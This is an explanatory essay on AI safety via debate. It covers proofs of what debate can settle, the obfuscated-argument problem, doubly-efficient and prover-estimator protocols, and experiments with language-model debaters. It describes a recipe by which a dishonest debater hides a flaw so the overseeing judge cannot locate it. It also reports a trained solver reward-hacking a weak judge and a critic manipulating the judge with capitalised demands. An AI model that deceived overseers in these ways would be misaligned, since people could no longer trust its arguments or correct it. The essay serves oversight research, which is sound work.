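Most arguments that people want to oversee cannot be written in Lean, so no program can check their steps. Debate is a proposal for checking them anyway. One AI system, Alice, defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. A second system, Bob, disputes one of them, and Alice has to split that one further. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to decide. The judge decides only that last claim, whereas judges in Ought's experiment with film reviews had to assess every step of an argument.

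Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. The first number is right and the second should be 10, so her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half. After about seven rounds of halving, Alice is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can refute this by dividing it by 7. The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and test one number at the end. If Alice had said 25, she could have answered every challenge correctly.

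### What an ideal debate can settle

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worked out how much a judge could learn this way by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, this judge can settle only questions that are easy to answer. If one system can show it an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly and take a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

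The proof uses the fact that every question in PSPACE can take the form "Is there a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on, for which a simple final check succeeds?" The full tree of statements and replies may be exponentially large, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both players always choose their best move, the result of that path is the answer for the whole tree. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole path. For any question of size n that a debate can settle, there is a debate in which the number of look-ups the judge makes in the transcript grows only with log n.

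The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. To challenge Alice's false count of the primes up to 2^200, Bob has to know which half of the range she has miscounted, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100 steps (10^30). They call the result an analogy. Their practical hope rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

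### A flaw that nobody can locate

Two years later, experiments with people cast doubt on this claim. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew too little physics to solve the problems themselves. At first dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, they let debaters question a copy of their opponent (in practice a teammate) who had not seen the later stages of the debate. The researchers then found a tactic they could not stop. A dishonest debater could build an argument in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither knew where.

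Factoring gives the simplest example. Let N be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the possible values of N's smaller factor into 100 ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and for each range makes the subclaim "there is no factor in this range".

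Exactly one subclaim is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows that Alice is wrong, but both of them should be 99% confident in each subclaim. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees Alice defend a true statement. If Bob could always pick the right range, he could find the factor by repeating the procedure on smaller and smaller ranges, but nobody can solve that problem.

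We can infer almost nothing about an argument's conclusion from 99% confidence in each of its 100 subclaims, because how likely the conclusion is to be true also depends on how the errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Chance that each subclaim is true | Chance that all 100 are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is false | 99% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 99% | 37% |
| Either all are true or all are false | 99% | 99% |

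More levels make the false claim harder to find. If Alice splits each of her 100 subclaims into 100, and each of those into 100, there are a million small claims, and a random path reaches the false one once in a million debates.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate in practice, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to locate the flaw proves nothing. They give a more general recipe, in which the dishonest debater supports a false claim F by choosing a statement A that has about an even chance of being true given that F is false, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". The second subclaim is false if A is true; otherwise the first is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true therefore can't tell which one to attack. Splitting both subclaims in the same way with further uncertain statements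 gives four subclaims, only one of them false, and after seven levels there are 128.

### Why the honest debater cannot just say so

Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, even though he can't find it, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is very probably sound and the other says very probably contains a mistake. The judge can check individual steps, but they are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the dishonest one.

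Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two examples had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to decide the small claims in favour of the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The debaters could also argue about whether the argument is suspicious as a whole. This works if Bob can explain his suspicion. But an expert may distrust an approach only because similar approaches have gone wrong on many earlier problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can defend with an explicit argument that a layperson can check.

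As far as they could tell, the researchers could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments show that skilled people can use the tactic, but not how often trained AI systems would discover it.

Iterated amplification has the same problem, even though it has no opponent. A person who asks whether N is prime could give the 100 questions about ranges to copies of the model. If the copies can't factor N, each would answer "no factor here", and 99 of the 100 answers would be right. The person would then combine the answers and wrongly conclude that N is prime. According to the discussion of their post, an obfuscated argument corresponds to a split containing questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. From the top of the tree, such a split can look just like a good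 one, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to unpack the whole tree.

### Writing out the whole argument

If Alice has to write out every step in a form that people can check, she can't hide a mistake behind a subclaim that nobody knows how to settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds a protocol on this idea. Alice carries out a computation and writes down all its steps, some of which may be questions about human judgement. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

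"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if a computation takes T steps, an honest debater can win with work proportional to T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater can do this by repeating every step and comparing the results with the opponent's. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T. The protocol is doubly efficient because the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge.

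Human judgement is rarely so definite, and a second protocol allows for this. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine improves learning and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate what percentage of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. If Bob doesn't object, they draw a random number together, so that neither can influence it, and use it with Alice's 75% to decide whether the study stays out.

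Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a limit K on how sensitive the result is. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements that the judge needs then grows with K². If an argument has 10,000 steps and fails when any step fails, K is about 10,000 and K² is about 100 million, so checking every step would take far fewer judgements. The protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 here.

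Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With K equal to 1, the published formula requires about 20 million samples of human judgement. Its constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a practical version would use far fewer samples.

The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write the whole argument. To show in this way that N has no factors, she would have to list more divisions than any computer could perform, so the judge could safely reject her. But the arguments for some true conclusions are also too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer in a short computation, while the version that people can judge is too long for the model to produce. Recursive debate was attractive because only a small part of that long version would have had to be spelled out. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) still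 aims to keep the work feasible on both sides, but studies protocols with a single system instead of two opponents.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursive debate and gives Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is, rather than find the mistake, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

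1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the claim itself. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
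5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

In the factoring example, Bob can defeat Alice's argument without knowing where the mistake is. He says that the chance of N being prime is 0, gives each of the 100 subclaims a 99% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a range and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 99% is too high.

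The theorem turns this into a general guarantee. Let d be the number of levels and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every subclaim and uses an argument with sensitivity at most ρ, her average reward is at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction p of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average reward to

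p / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that he can make smaller by computing more. Honest answers therefore earn more. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as there are few subclaims at each level. With q subclaims his work grows with 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims and 2 × 10^90 for 100. (In the factoring example, Bob's estimates happen to be easy to write down.)

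The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no usable way to find him. It starts with uniform guesses and corrects them wherever Alice could exploit them, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has during a real debate. Developers would have to hope that training produces him.

### Arguments that are not stable

The sensitivity ρ has an exact definition. Take the true answers to the subclaims, and suppose that each is replaced by a wrong answer with a probability of at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε. (Three of the six authors joined after finding an error in the paper's original theorem, and the version of July 2026 uses this corrected definition.)

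Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. If 40 of 60 studies support it, ten of those 40 have to be wrong before the drug loses its majority. The most damaging pattern of errors overturns ten of the 40 at random. Each of the 40 is then overturned with probability 1/4, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

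| Argument | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the drug, and a majority is needed | 4 | 4% |
| 51 of 100 studies support it, and a majority is needed | 51 | 51% |
| 100 steps, all of which must hold | 100 | 100% |

Mathematical proofs belong in the last row, but the second row shows that the problem occurs outside mathematics too. An argument from many pieces of evidence is also unstable if the evidence is nearly balanced.

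Stability protects an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose she has a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob can say that the theorem is certainly false, give each step a 99% chance of being correct, and claim that exactly one is wrong, as he did in the factoring example. Each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can win back only 0.01 by challenging one. With the 60 studies, Bob can't deny the conclusion outright without being wrong about at least one study by 25 percentage points or more, and Alice can challenge that study.

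The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even if their conclusions are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since dishonest arguments still fail. But an honest system could be unable to prove a correct answer it has found. The protocol therefore prevents obfuscated arguments from succeeding, but it does not solve the problem that Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to distinguish them from honest arguments that are just as long and unstable.

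A stable argument also makes training feasible. Suppose each claim has nine subclaims, six of them true, and holds if a majority are true. Then ρ is 3. Over three levels, a random search would need on the order of 9^3 = 729 debates to find a flaw, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after roughly 3^3 = 27. If all nine subclaims have to be true, ρ is 9 and this advantage disappears.

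### Why formal proofs escape the problem

A formal proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one wrong step ruins it. This does no harm if the checker is reliable enough, because the risk depends on ρ multiplied by the chance of error in each step. If a checker lets through one bad step in a billion, a 100-step proof has at most a one in ten million chance of being wrong. A human judge who is 99% sure of each step can't give a comparable guarantee.

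The checker can also find a faulty step without being told where to look. It checks the steps one by one and stops at the faulty one, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, whether there are 100 or a million. An opponent who can find mistakes would save very little of that work.

Proof assistants also place the burden of proof on the person who makes the claim. To use the factoring argument in Lean, Alice would have to prove each of her 100 subclaims. She could not, so the theorem would stay unproved, with 100 gaps. But in a recursive debate, a subclaim stands unless Bob shows it is false, so a claim that nobody can settle helps Alice.

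Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would work well if every important question could be divided into these two kinds of claim, which they call an optimistic hope. A long chain of informal judgements, each of which has to be right, fits neither kind.

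### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether a critic helps a weaker judge assess an answer that the judge can read in full. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its own answer and nobody replies. It used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

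| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs neither condition held, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, in which a critic who can't find the mistake can do little to help the judge.

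How much debate helps also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which less confident participants gained more from debate. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance.

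These studies used debate to judge finished answers, whereas the original proposal was to train models with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training of this kind at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether they were right. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When a copy of the solver criticised each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

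The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to manipulate the judge. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in capital letters that demanded a verdict against the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs with no limit on critique length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

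Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training models with prover-estimator debate. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters and debated questions about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the models were small, the trees were shallow and the verdicts on the final claims were unreliable, so the results don't rule out simpler explanations.

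Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and the other experiments did not set out to either. Their judges could read the whole answer, and the tasks did not require a long tree of subclaims. The results support using a capable critic when a mistake can be found. For arguments where nobody can find the mistake, the 2020 physics debates are still more direct evidence than any of these newer experiments.
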